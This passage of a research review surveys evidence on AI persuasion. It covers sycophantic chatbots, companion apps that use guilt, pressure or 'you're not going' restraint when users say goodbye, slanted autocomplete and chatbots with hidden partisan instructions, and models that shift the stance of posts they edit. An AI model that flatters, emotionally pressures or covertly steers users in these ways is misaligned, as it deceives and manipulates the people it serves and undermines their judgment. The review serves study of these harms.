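GPT-4.5 raised more money in both experiments, but by less than a third of a cent per post. Its posts were more positive in tone and used more moral language, each by about one standard deviation. Negative tone did not differ significantly, so fear and guilt are unlikely to explain the extra money.

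Positive wording might explain why the GPT-4.5 posts raised more money, but those posts also had longer words and a more varied vocabulary. All the writers, human and AI, were allowed to use emotional language, so the experiments show which writer raised more money but not whether emotion was the reason. Caffier and colleagues suggest several other explanations, including that the model writes more polished text.

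### Getting people to read at all

Participants in these experiments had agreed to read the messages or join the conversations, usually for pay. Outside a study, most people can scroll past such messages. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that AI's success in experiments has not carried over to real-world persuasion. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) argues that survey experiments probably overstate the risk to democracy because chatbots can't force users into openly persuasive conversations.

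Emotional wording could matter more when a text has to compete for attention. Suppose 1,000 people see a post. With a factual opening, 50 of them read it and their opinions move by 10 points on average, while with an emotional opening, 100 read it and their opinions move by 8. The emotional version persuades each reader less, but it shifts the average opinion of all 1,000 people by 0.8 points, compared with 0.5 for the factual one.

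Those figures are invented, and the evidence doesn't establish how large the difference in attention would be. Caffier and colleagues found that people were more likely to press "like" on the GPT-4.5 posts, but everyone saw all six posts, so the result reflects approval rather than attention. Among the misleading posts on X that Drolsbach and colleagues studied, negative ones received more reposts than neutral ones but fewer views.

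## Flattery and emotional pressure in chatbot conversations

People open a chatbot themselves, often to talk about their own problems, whereas a post has to compete for their attention. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, report that 33% of 2,028 British adults had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year. Each chatbot reply also depends on what the user has just written, so an angry husband and a guilty one can get different answers about divorce, while an article would be the same for both.

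### How chatbots respond to feelings

The user's tone can change the quality of the answer. Bernays, Henriques Pereira and Menges (2026), in *How Human Is AI?*, had people use GPT-4o to write a public statement for a toy company facing health complaints. Participants then asked for improvements while expressing praise, anger, blame or no emotion. Raters who didn't know which emotion each person had expressed scored the improvement from 1 to 5. It averaged 3.70 after praise and 3.53 after anger, compared with 2.84 after neutral requests. Blame made no significant difference. The researchers adjusted for prompt length, but emotional prompts may also have asked for different changes.

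Tone might also affect the advice a chatbot gives, though the evidence is weaker. In a second task, about whether the company should warn its customers, the differences between the groups narrowly missed statistical significance. The paper's abstract and results section are also inconsistent about which emotion had which effect.

Readers often find a chatbot's replies understanding. In the first experiment in *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (Festor, Snels and Kleinberg, 2026), 641 people rated relationship advice written by humans or by GPT-4. GPT-4's advice scored higher for detecting the other person's feelings (4.08 against 3.56 out of 5) and for wanting to engage with them (4.23 against 3.92). The scores for seeming to share those feelings did not differ significantly. The researchers had selected the texts that earlier readers found most human, so ordinary chatbot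 advice might score differently.

### Saying goodbye to a companion app

Companion apps such as Replika and Character.ai offer chatbots as friends, partners or fictional characters. Their makers earn money from subscriptions, in-app purchases and sometimes advertising, so they have a reason to prolong conversations. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) studied what happens when a user tries to leave. In records from three chatbots, users said goodbye in about 12% to 23% of conversations, and more often in long ones.

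The researchers then audited six popular apps, using GPT-4o to write the user's side of 200 conversations on each. After four exchanges, the researchers sent a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now", and two of them judged whether the app's reply was manipulative. The abstract calls these "real farewells", although no real user was trying to leave.

The share of manipulative replies was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai. The average for these five is 37%, the paper's headline figure. Including Flourish, a well-being app that produced no manipulative replies, lowers the average to 31%.

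The audit doesn't show that companies planned these replies. The researchers talked to popular characters on PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, and a possessive character's replies may have come from its script. A model could also have learned such lines from fiction, where people often beg each other to stay. De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether developers' instructions or training caused the behaviour.

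Two experiments tested how people react. In one, 1,161 US adults talked for 15 minutes to a chatbot the researchers had built, then sent a goodbye message. The chatbot replied with an ordinary farewell or one of five manipulative messages based on the audit, and participants could leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes.

For the other experiment, the researchers recruited 1,186 people and analysed responses from 1,137. Participants imagined using an invented app instead of talking to a chatbot. They read one goodbye and the app's reply, then rated how likely they would be to stop using the app. The table combines the audit with both experiments.

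| Reply to a goodbye | Share of manipulative replies in real apps | Messages sent afterwards to the test chatbot | Wish to leave the imagined app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary farewell | – | 0.23 | 45.6 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 34% | 0.98 | 47.9 |
| Claims of neglect ("Please don't leave, I need you!") | 21% | 0.93 | 70.0 |
| Pressure to answer | 20% | 1.46 | 60.2 |
| Fear of missing out ("I want to say one more thing") | 16% | 3.60 | 43.0 |
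| Restraint ("No, you're not going") | 13% | 1.59 | 73.8 |

The paper's claim that manipulation increases engagement "by up to 14×" comes from the third column. That is a large multiple of a very small number, since most people sent nothing more after an ordinary farewell. The message about one more thing kept people in the chat for 98 seconds on average, compared with 16 seconds after an ordinary farewell.

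Many of those who wrote back were still trying to leave. In 250 such conversations, 75% of participants repeated that they were going, and 43% replied politely. Statistical analysis linked the extra engagement to curiosity and anger, but not to guilt or enjoyment. Guilt may require a longer relationship with the chatbot than a 15-minute conversation. In a further experiment, the message about one more thing worked equally well after 5 minutes of conversation and after 15.

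People rated all five messages as more manipulative than an ordinary farewell. But the message that kept them longest did not significantly increase their wish to leave the imagined app, so a company might have little commercial reason to remove it. None of the experiments tested whether such messages affect how often people return to a real app.

### How a model learns to agree

Flattery is harder to recognise than begging a user to stay, because it can pass for good advice. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter its user at the expense of accuracy. The usual explanation is that people who rate a model's answers tend to prefer agreement, so preference tuning rewards it. Even a modest difference in reward can make agreeable answers much more common. Users then rate the finished model highly for confirming their beliefs, and developers may use those ratings in later training.

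Users seem to prefer agreement. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which people rated sycophantic answers 9% to 15% higher in quality than critical ones. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 500 people tried three unlabelled chatbots, one sycophantic, one neutral and one challenging. When asked which they would like to keep talking to, 54.6% chose the sycophantic one. These people were more likely than those who chose another chatbot to say that their choice had understood them best, but no more likely to say that it had given the most useful advice.

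Cheng and colleagues argue that tuning models on users' ratings has probably made them more sycophantic, but they did not train a model to test this. Kirk and colleagues found that users rated a model designed to seek a relationship 11 points out of 100 more engaging than a colder version in the first session, but only 4 points more by the twentieth. Developers who tune a model on first impressions would therefore overestimate how much users will like this behaviour later.

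Cheng and colleagues found that 11 models, including GPT-4o, approved of what a user had done or planned to do 49% more often than people did, on average. One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. The researchers chose posts where the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong, and the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases.

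These rates leave out answers that did not clearly approve or disapprove. A typical model gave a clear verdict on only 885 of 3,027 general requests for advice. The share of all answers that flatter users may therefore be lower than these rates.

Sycophancy slants a model's answers towards the user's own views. Two people on opposite sides of a quarrel could each receive replies from the same model saying they were right. ChatGPT's answers shift slightly towards a user's own political party when its memory is on, which may be an example of this.

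### Confidence and willingness to reconsider

Cheng and colleagues asked 800 people to discuss a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. After eight rounds of conversation, those whose chatbot endorsed them rated themselves 1.04 points (25%) more in the right on a seven-point scale. They were also 0.49 points (10%) less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. Effects were larger in two experiments with imagined conflicts, where people felt 43% and 62% more in the right.

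The sycophantic answers influenced people by taking their side, and a warm, human style did not add to that influence. Friendly and machine-like versions of the same advice produced no significant difference in how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends. Telling people that the advice came from a human instead of AI did not change those outcomes either.

These effects come from comparing a chatbot that approved with one that disapproved, so criticism could account for some of the difference between the groups. The researchers did not include a neutral chatbot because people often interpreted neutral answers as approval.

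Ibrahim and colleagues did use a neutral chatbot, with a second model removing any approving language from its answers. In their experiment with 1,099 people, discussing a conflict once with a sycophantic chatbot did not make participants blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than discussing it with the neutral one. The two teams asked different questions, so their results don't directly contradict each other, but they suggest that much of what Cheng and colleagues measured could be the effect of hearing criticism, which a sycophantic chatbot withholds.

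*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) compared an objective chatbot, an ordinary one and two sycophantic ones. People's confidence in their opinions rose by an average of 0.38 points on a five-point scale, with no significant difference between the chatbots. Confidence fell in 13.9% of discussions with the objective chatbot and 3.6% of those with the ordinary one, but the overall difference in how often it fell was not quite significant after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.056). Participants also rated the objective chatbot as less respectful.

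Agreement may therefore preserve people's confidence more than increase it. That could still matter, because people often ask for advice when they are unsure and might need an honest objection.

### Three weeks of flattery

Ibrahim and colleagues tested repeated exposure by randomly assigning 1,364 US adults to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot discussed personal problems in 12 sessions over three weeks. The researchers chose topics where flattery could do harm, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

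People who used the sycophantic chatbot became almost as inclined to ask it for personal advice as to ask close friends and family. The gap was 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale than for people who used the neutral chatbot. Users of the sycophantic chatbot were also slightly less satisfied with their real-world social interactions (5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70), although the researchers had registered this measure as exploratory.

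Other feared effects did not appear. The sycophantic group spent about as much time with other people as the neutral group did. They were no less intellectually humble, did not become more certain of their views and did not feel significantly less understood by others. Their lower satisfaction seems to come from comparing friends with the chatbot. Three weeks may be too short to show whether they would eventually see their friends less.

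### Attachment without better health

Kirk and colleagues tested relationship-seeking behaviour in a chatbot, which differs from merely agreeing with the user. They used a steering vector, a pattern added to a model's internal activity, to make five versions of Llama 3.1 70B. The versions ranged from cold and formal to very friendly, with humour, simulated emotion and personal interest in the user. For four weeks, 2,028 British adults each talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday.

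Compared with the colder versions, the friendlier ones left people 6 points sadder on a 100-point scale when conversations ended and increased their intention to seek AI companionship by 5.8 points. Moderately friendly versions produced the most attachment, while the friendliest put some people off. By the researchers' measure, the median model released in 2025 was a little less friendly than the version with the strongest effects.

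Friendlier chatbot versions improved people's mood immediately after a conversation, but the benefit shrank over the month. They had no measurable effect on emotional health, a combined score for depression, anxiety and well-being. The estimated difference was 0.00 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from −0.05 to 0.05, narrow enough to rule out all but a very small average effect. The study also found no effect on loneliness or social connection.

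The average could hide differences between people. For 23% of participants, attachment grew while enjoyment fell, which the researchers treat as a possible sign of dependence. They estimate that for every 23 people who used a friendlier version instead of a colder one, one more person developed this pattern. They inferred the pattern from trends in ratings over four weeks, so it is not a diagnosis of addiction.

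### Heavy use and loneliness

De Freitas and colleagues cite their own earlier studies, in which AI companions reduced loneliness by making people feel heard. But *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a review, describes a 21-day trial in which 183 people either chatted daily with an AI companion or played word games. The chatbot had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships, and the word games were more habit-forming.

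The most cited evidence of harm concerns heavy use. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned participants to text or one of two voices, and to personal, impersonal or free conversation. At the end of the study, people who had spent more time with the chatbot were lonelier, saw others less and were more emotionally dependent on it, even after the researchers adjusted for their levels at the start.

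The researchers did not randomise how long people used ChatGPT, so this result doesn't show that heavy use caused loneliness. A difficult month might make someone both lonelier and more likely to talk to a chatbot. Loneliness fell slightly on average over the four weeks, but without a group that used no chatbot, the researchers could not rule out other causes, such as holidays.

The randomised conditions gave mixed results. For the same amount of use, people with a voice chatbot were less lonely and less dependent than those who typed, but this advantage shrank with longer use. People assigned personal conversations were slightly lonelier but less dependent than those assigned open-ended ones. Most participants had little dependence to begin with, and the average after the first week was 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5.

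Emotional use is also concentrated among relatively few people. Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, used software to look for emotional cues in more than 3 million conversations and found that a small number of users produced a disproportionate share of those cues. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, carried out this research and the 28-day trial with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

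In a longer study, *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 people who had chosen to use Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Those who still used chatbots intensively, for companionship, or to share personal matters had lower well-being, mainly because they spent less time with other people in person. The indirect links from earlier use to later well-being were small, at 0.02 to 0.03 standard deviations.

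The study adjusted for well-being at the start, which makes it more informative than a single survey. But it measured later chatbot use, time with other people and later well-being at the same time. People who lost touch with friends for other reasons might have turned to chatbots afterwards. Nearly two thirds of the original participants did not return, and those who did may differ from the rest.

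### Lawsuits over suicide and self-harm

The most serious claims about chatbot harm come from individual cases. Cheng and colleagues mention high-profile incidents linking sycophancy to delusions, self-harm and suicide. Families have sued Character.AI and OpenAI after teenagers died by suicide, alleging that the companies' chatbots were unsafe by design. Kirk and colleagues connect such lawsuits to the concern that models prioritize continued engagement over safety.

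The families' claims are allegations. OpenAI announced parental controls for ChatGPT in 2025, after the parents of one teenager sued the company.

A single case can establish that something is possible. A complete chat log can show whether a chatbot endorsed a delusion, supplied a method of self-harm or urged someone to get help. A company's internal documents can show what its staff knew. Such evidence may be enough to identify and fix a dangerous failure, even a rare one.

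No one can tell from a chat log what the person would have done without the chatbot. People may turn to a chatbot because they are already in crisis, and some of the more than a billion users would come to harm even if chatbots had no effect. Cases that reach court are also not a random sample, so they can't show how common such harm is or whether chatbots prevent more of it than they cause.

The trials have the opposite weakness, because they can miss rare harms. Suppose a chatbot seriously harmed one user in 10,000. A trial with 2,028 people would have about an 82% chance of including no such case, while a billion users would include 100,000. Kirk and colleagues also monitored their participants' welfare throughout, which ordinary users cannot expect. The researchers accept that chatbots may harm vulnerable people, even though their trial found no average effect on health.

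## How slanted text shifts the views of readers and writers

A model can influence people through suggestions or summaries that favour one side of an issue, even if it doesn't flatter them or openly argue for anything. Users may encounter this slant while busy with something else, such as writing a post. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) call this "latent persuasion" in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*. It can happen without anyone intending to persuade, and people who write with a slanted model can pass the slant on to their own readers.

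In most experiments on slanted text, researchers gave the model its slant on purpose. These experiments can show how much a slanted model influences people, but not how much of that influence would come from ordinary training. A few researchers tested the slant that models already had, and only their results are direct evidence about the effect of training data.

### Writing with a slanted assistant

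Jakesch and colleagues asked 1,506 people in the United States to reply to a mock Reddit post about whether social media is good for society. About two thirds of them wrote with an assistant that used GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, and the rest wrote without one as a control group. Whenever a writer paused, the assistant suggested a continuation, which the writer could accept word by word. Hidden instructions made the assistant argue that social media was good when helping one group of writers and that it was bad when helping another.

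One hidden instruction was not enough to keep GPT-3's suggestions on the intended side, because when a participant argued strongly for one side, the model tended to continue in the same direction. The researchers therefore inserted a second instruction just before the participant's latest sentence, and 86% of the full sentences GPT-3 then suggested supported the intended side. Without the second instruction, an assistant would probably have less influence on writers who have already made their position clear.

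The suggestions changed what people wrote. In the control group, 28% of sentences argued that social media was good and 38% that it was bad. People with the favourable assistant were "2.04 times more likely" to argue that it was good. That figure comes from a logistic regression, so it is probably an odds ratio. If so, the share rose from 28% to about 44%, not 57%. The critical assistant had an effect of similar size in the other direction.

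Convenience explains part of this result. The posts of people who finished in under 160 seconds shifted furthest towards the assistant's side. But the posts of people who spent four to six minutes on their five sentences also shifted, and on average participants wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggested words.

Participants' opinions shifted too. In a survey after the task, 45% of those with the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of the control group. Each assistant moved opinions by about 0.2 standard deviations, but in opposite directions, so the mere presence of an assistant can't explain the shift. The researchers did not ask for opinions before the task, so they could compare groups but not track how any one person's view changed.

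Few participants noticed the slant. Only 10% of those whose assistant agreed with them considered its suggestions unbalanced, compared with 30% of those whose assistant disagreed.

### Autocomplete compared with a list of arguments

The assistant might have changed opinions simply by giving people arguments they hadn't thought of. Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and four colleagues tested this in two preregistered experiments with 2,582 people, published in *Science Advances* in 2026. Dolan (2026) describes both experiments in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*.

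In one experiment, 1,485 people wrote a short essay about standardised tests in education. Some received suggestions of about 24 words from GPT-3.5 that favoured the tests. Others read a fixed list of the model's arguments and then wrote without help, and a control group had neither. Afterwards everyone answered a survey that hid the question about testing among unrelated ones.

People who wrote with the slanted suggestions ended up nearly half a point closer to the model's position than the control group, on a scale from 1 to 5. The suggestions also had a stronger effect than the list, so new information can't be the whole explanation. But the comparison doesn't prove that writing made the difference, because a reader can skim a list and forget it, while suggestions keep appearing in the middle of the text the person is working on.

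About 30% of participants who had the assistant accepted none of its words, and their opinions shifted as well. This group was self-selected, but that probably strengthens the finding. In the social media experiment, people who disagreed with the assistant accepted fewer suggestions, so those who accepted none may have started further from its position.

The other experiment measured opinions weeks before the writing task, which the earlier work had not done. Its 1,097 participants wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for people convicted of felonies, genetically modified organisms or fracking, with suggestions from GPT-4 that leaned left or right depending on the topic. For example, if a participant typed "In my view", the assistant might add that the death penalty should be illegal because it violates the US Constitution, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape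 views on social issues*. Participants' opinions again moved towards the assistant's side, while the control group's did not change.

Williams-Ceci suggests several explanations. People may adjust their opinions to match what they have written, or work out what they think from it. The suggested arguments may also be fresher in their minds when they reach the survey. This last explanation best fits people who accepted no suggestions, although suggestions could also steer what those people wrote in their own words.

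### Why the warnings failed

About three quarters of the people who received suggestions called them "reasonable and balanced", and most denied that the assistant had influenced them. The researchers therefore expected a warning to help. In the second experiment, they told some participants about the bias before the writing task and others immediately afterwards, but neither message reduced the shift. According to Science News, they also tried a disclaimer like the one in ChatGPT that tells users to check important information, and people remained just as susceptible.

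A more specific message can reduce a model's influence, at least in conversation. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, measured how well a language model talked people out of misconceptions. Telling participants that the model leaned towards the party they opposed made it 23% less persuasive with a light version of the message and 28% less with a heavy one. Both versions reduced persuasion more than a message that mentioned bias without giving its direction.

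The warning "this tool favours the other party" may reduce persuasion more than "this tool is biased" because only the first shows readers which claims to doubt. It also gives them a reason to dismiss the model as an opponent. This has a drawback, since the people who discounted the model kept more of their misconceptions. Even the stronger warning left about 72% of the persuasive effect in place.

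### Partisan chatbots and a city budget

Unlike autocomplete, a conversation lets users question a slanted claim. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) tested whether that protects people. They recruited 299 Americans, half Democrats and half Republicans, and gave each a liberal, conservative or neutral version of GPT-3.5 without mentioning that it might be biased. Hidden instructions supplied the slant and specified which side to take on each topic.

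Participants first gave their opinions on two obscure topics, then asked a conservative, liberal or neutral chatbot about them and answered again. One topic was covenant marriage, a stricter legal form of marriage that conservatives tend to support. On conservative-supported topics, the odds of a more conservative change in opinion were about 2.7 times as high for Democrats who used the conservative chatbot as for those who used the neutral one. Republicans who used the liberal chatbot moved towards the liberal position.

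In a second task, participants played a mayor who had to divide money among four services. They showed the chatbot a first budget, discussed it and submitted a final version. The table gives the average change in each service's share, in percentage points, for people whose chatbot opposed their party's politics.

| Participants and chatbot | Education | Welfare | Public safety | Veterans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
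| Democrats, conservative chatbot | −5.7 | −2.7 | +3.0 | +5.5 |
| Republicans, liberal chatbot | +5.0 | +3.4 | −6.6 | −1.8 |

These are large changes after an average of about five messages, but no real money was at stake, and the task invited advice. Almost half the participants asked the chatbot what it thought of the budget. On the obscure topics, only about 6% asked for its opinion, and most began by asking what the topic was.

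Just over half of the people who used a partisan chatbot recognised that it was biased, and the researchers found no sign that recognising the bias protected them from being swayed. There were about 50 people in each combination of party and chatbot, so the researchers could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

In Fisher and colleagues' study, Republicans who used the conservative chatbot did not move significantly further on conservative topics than those who used the neutral one, perhaps because they already agreed. The largest budget changes came from people whose chatbot opposed their politics. These results don't support the paper's claim that people whose chatbot shared their politics shifted even more strongly. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports a similar asymmetry. Conversations meant to weaken people's political views made them less confident for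 up to 21 days, while conversations meant to strengthen those views had no such effect.

The partisan chatbots emphasised different things from the neutral one, but their persuasive techniques were not noticeably different. The conservative version talked more about safety and gratitude to veterans, and the liberal version more about equity and vulnerable residents. If slant lies mainly in what a text includes, softening its words won't remove it. *Can AI Debias the News?* (2026) supports this. When a model replaced emotive words in partisan news with milder synonyms, conservative readers did not rate the articles as any less biased or more trustworthy.

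### Eight weeks of covert argument

All of these participants had to write or talk about a subject that somebody else chose. In November 2026, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla published a field experiment in which users chose their own subjects. They built a chatbot with web search, voice and a phone version, and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After four weeks, once people were used to the chatbot, the researchers randomly assigned 3,160 of them to different versions for another eight weeks.

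Over eight weeks, some participants used a chatbot with hidden instructions to argue against their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. It was told to do this only when the subject came up naturally, and at most once per conversation. The other participants used the chatbot without those instructions. At the end, some of them had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

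The covert version moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations and the open conversation by 0.36, about ten times as much. The researchers also estimated how votes would shift if a proposed payment of $1,500 a month were on a ballot. Covert argument would have moved 1% of votes in the intended direction, and the open conversation 21%. The 1-point figure is not statistically significant (95% interval from −1.6 to 3.7), so the true effect of covert argument on votes could be zero and is very unlikely to be near 21 points.

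Basic income came up in only about 3.4% of the covert group's conversations with the chatbot, although the researchers had picked it because it fits easily into talk about jobs and money. After five weeks, only a third of the group had seen it mentioned. The researchers then added an economics news story and suggested economic topics on the home screen for all participants, but 40% of the covert group still never saw a mention of basic income.

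The rarity of covert arguments explains only part of why they persuaded people less than the open conversation did. The hidden instructions raised the share of people who saw at least one of the intended arguments by 51 percentage points. The open conversation had an effect of 0.36, so if a covert argument had worked as well, the average effect would have been about half as large, or 0.18. The actual effect was less than a fifth of that. People whose earlier conversations offered more openings received 2.4 times as many covert arguments as those with few openings, but were no more persuaded.

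The covert arguments were also short. The sentences that named basic income totaled a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 when the arguments were open. People may not give much thought to a passing remark in an answer about household bills.

An extra test by the same team helps separate the effect of the covert style from that of the lack of openings. In the third week, before the main experiment began, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot. Similar hidden instructions made the chatbot either favourable or balanced.

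| Condition | Who chose the subject | Shift, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Covert argument about basic income, eight weeks | The user | 0.034 |
| Covert praise of social media, one assigned discussion | The researchers | 0.168 |
| Open argument about basic income, one conversation | The researchers | 0.36 |

The subjects and survey questions differ, so the rows are only roughly comparable. Still, covert slant seems to have had much more influence when people had to talk about the subject. The shift of 0.168 is close to the 0.2 that Jakesch and colleagues found with a writing assistant on the same question.

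Even this restrained effort made people in the covert group slightly more likely to think the chatbot was biased or trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to keep using it. These effects ranged from 0.11 to 0.13 standard deviations. The covert group sent about as many messages as the control group, so any loss of users would come later, if at all.

### Reasons for the gap

Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) point out in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* that most research on AI persuasion measures attitudes after forced exposure. Outside a study, a slanted autocomplete tool can change someone's view of the death penalty only if that person writes about it, which is uncommon. Kalla and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for late September 2026, during the US midterm campaign. About 0.5% of American conversations with Claude were about elections and voting, and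 about 5.75% were about politics, public policy and social issues more broadly.

Timing also matters, because most of these experiments measured opinions within minutes. The covert arguments about basic income could be weeks old by the final survey, whereas people answered the same questions straight after the open conversation. Participants in the covert group who had an opening for the subject in the last 24 hours shifted by 0.099 standard deviations, and those with one in the last seven days shifted by 0.059. This suggests that the effect fades, although people who talk about money just before a survey may differ from the rest. The assigned discussion of social media had a more lasting effect, 60% of which remained after three weeks.

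Writing may also have its own effect on people's views. Someone who argues for a position in their own essay engages with it more than someone who reads a remark at the end of a recipe for cheap dinners. None of the experiments compared writing and reading with the same claims, length and delay, so nobody knows how much writing adds.

How unfamiliar a topic is probably matters less than one might expect. Fisher and colleagues deliberately chose topics that few people knew, which should make opinions easier to change. But Williams-Ceci and colleagues found shifts in an experiment that included the death penalty, a familiar topic. Views on basic income hardly changed in ordinary use, even though the researchers chose that topic partly because few Americans have firm views on it.

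Tadepalli describes experiments before national elections in the United States, Canada and Poland in which chatbots moved voters several times as much as typical political advertisements. Tadepalli doubts that laboratory results carry over to real life, arguing that if campaigns everywhere have access to such a tool, its effects should be visible by now. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, also thinks real-world influence may be harder to achieve.

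That argument is stronger against deliberate campaigns than against a slant built into a popular model. Researchers can look for a change after a campaign begins because it has a start date and a target. But a model's slant reaches all its users at once and may shift slowly from version to version, so they have no unaffected group for comparison.

The field experiment doesn't settle the question either. Its chatbot had to find a way to bring up one subject, whereas a model with an ordinary slant can favour one side in its answer to any political question, and on many subjects at the same time. But such a model usually isn't instructed to change anyone's mind.

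### Models with their ordinary slant

Models take sides when people ask for help with writing. *IssueBench* (2025) tested eight models with realistic writing requests that mentioned a political issue but did not specify a position. Every model had a consistent default stance on at least 70% of the issues, though the public is divided on nearly all of them. The benchmark measured the models' output, not its effect on writers.

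In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) compared 43 models with US legislators, judges and voters. They found that models that seem moderate overall are often strongly partisan on particular topics, with positions that cancel out in the average. In a preregistered experiment, voters who discussed a policy issue with a model moved towards that model's measured position by 3.5 percentage points on average. People who knew chatbots well or followed politics closely were no more resistant than others.

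Of the experiments here, this one gives the most direct evidence that an ordinary slant changes opinions. Its 3.5-point effect is about a sixth of the 21 points from an openly persuasive conversation about basic income, though the two studies used different questions. Because the researchers assigned people to have the conversation, the estimate applies to people who discuss an issue with a chatbot, not to everyone who uses one.

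*Hidden Persuaders* (2024) examined how voters' support for Joe Biden and Donald Trump changed after they questioned AI models that had not been told to persuade them. Neutral voters and Biden supporters moved further towards Biden when the model's answers favoured him more, and Trump supporters tended to become less supportive of Trump after subtly pro-Biden answers. These are correlations, and some of the influence could run from the voter to the model, because a voter who is already warming to Biden may ask questions that produce favourable answers.

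A slant can also affect readers who only want facts. In *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026) compared summaries by GPT-4o with summaries from Wikipedia. According to *AI biases can influence people’s perception of history* (2026), 1,912 people read about the Seattle General Strike of 1919 and student protests in 1968 for greater ethnic minority representation in universities. The researchers asked GPT-4o to slant some of its summaries, while its other summaries had only the slant it already had.

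Even accurate summaries with no requested slant influenced opinions. In AlphaGalileo's *AI's hidden bias*, Karell calls the effects modest but says they could add up for people who often ask chatbots for facts. The comparison uses Wikipedia as the reference, and Wikipedia may itself be slanted. Both events were left-wing protests, so the results can't show whether GPT-4o would shift opinions in the same direction on an event such as a tax revolt.

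Fisher and colleagues also tested a neutral chatbot, which had no partisan instructions. On the topics that liberals tend to support, it moved both Democrats and Republicans in a liberal direction, and the deliberately liberal version had no further effect. This is another hint that a model's ordinary slant can shift views, although participants may instead have found multifamily housing more appealing once the chatbot explained what it is.

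Using an LLM to edit news articles seems less likely to add a political slant than using it to write them, but the evidence is limited. For *How LLMs Influence Perceived Bias in Journalism*, Kaeberlein and Alikanhi (2025) had GPT-4o edit 11 news articles and write new ones on the same subjects. Six people rated all the versions from −3 (left) to 3 (right) without knowing which were which. On average, they rated the edited articles 0.01 points further left than the originals, and the new ones 0.11 points further left.

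Articles that readers had rated as clearly left-wing or right-wing seemed more neutral after GPT-4o edited them. Some of that shift would happen even if GPT-4o changed nothing, because an article can get an extreme rating partly by chance, and a second rating then tends to be closer to the middle.

More worryingly, edited articles seemed slightly more factual than the originals, by 0.30 points on the same seven-point scale, and politely worded articles generally seemed more truthful. Kaeberlein and Alikanhi fear that a model could make a false or hostile article more believable by tidying it up. With six raters, the increase could easily be due to chance, and the ratings did not measure whether readers' own opinions changed.

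None of these experiments traces a change in opinion to a training corpus, since post-training and hidden instructions also shape a finished model's slant. Researchers could test the effect of the corpus by training two versions of a model on different text, letting people talk to one or the other, and comparing their opinions afterwards.

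## How small shifts can add up across a population

Experiments on writing assistants and chatbots usually measure one user at a time. Communication between people is called AI-mediated when an AI system rewrites, summarises or explains their messages. On a social network, a slant that the model adds to one person's post can reach readers who never used the model. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) measured how language models change the positions in people's posts, then calculated how those changes could affect the average opinion of a whole network.

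### Edits that change a post's position

The researchers gave nine models human-written tweets and single-sentence arguments on 13 contested topics. They told the models to improve the tweets and turn the arguments into posts, while keeping the user's voice and meaning. Five classifiers together scored every text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour) by comparing it with texts that people had labelled. The classifiers put 87% of the human tweets and 90% of the human arguments on the correct side.

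On most topics, the models shifted posts consistently towards one side. If they had only improved the writing, shifts towards each side would have roughly cancelled out. Gemma 3 12B, a small open model from Google, made tweets more favourable to abortion, feminism, acknowledging climate change, Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump, and less favourable to atheism.

Those results include only edits that stayed on the writer's side, because few people would publish a post that contradicts their own view. But the models also switched some posts to the opposite side. The table shows how often Gemma and GPT-5.6 Luna, the only proprietary model in the study, did this. The rows for gun control and the death penalty come from the task of turning arguments into posts.

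| Topic | Gemma: against to in favour | Gemma: in favour to against | Luna: against to in favour | Luna: in favour to against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feminism | 60.8% | 0.4% | 18.8% | 0.9% |
| Acknowledging climate change | 56.7% | 6.4% | 14.9% | 0.6% |
| Gun control | 31.6% | 0.2% | 20.8% | 0.6% |
| Abortion | 16.6% | 1.7% | 5.6% | 0.9% |
| Death penalty | 0.3% | 21.8% | 1.6% | 11.2% |
| Atheism | 1.3% | 19.3% | 3.6% | 1.5% |

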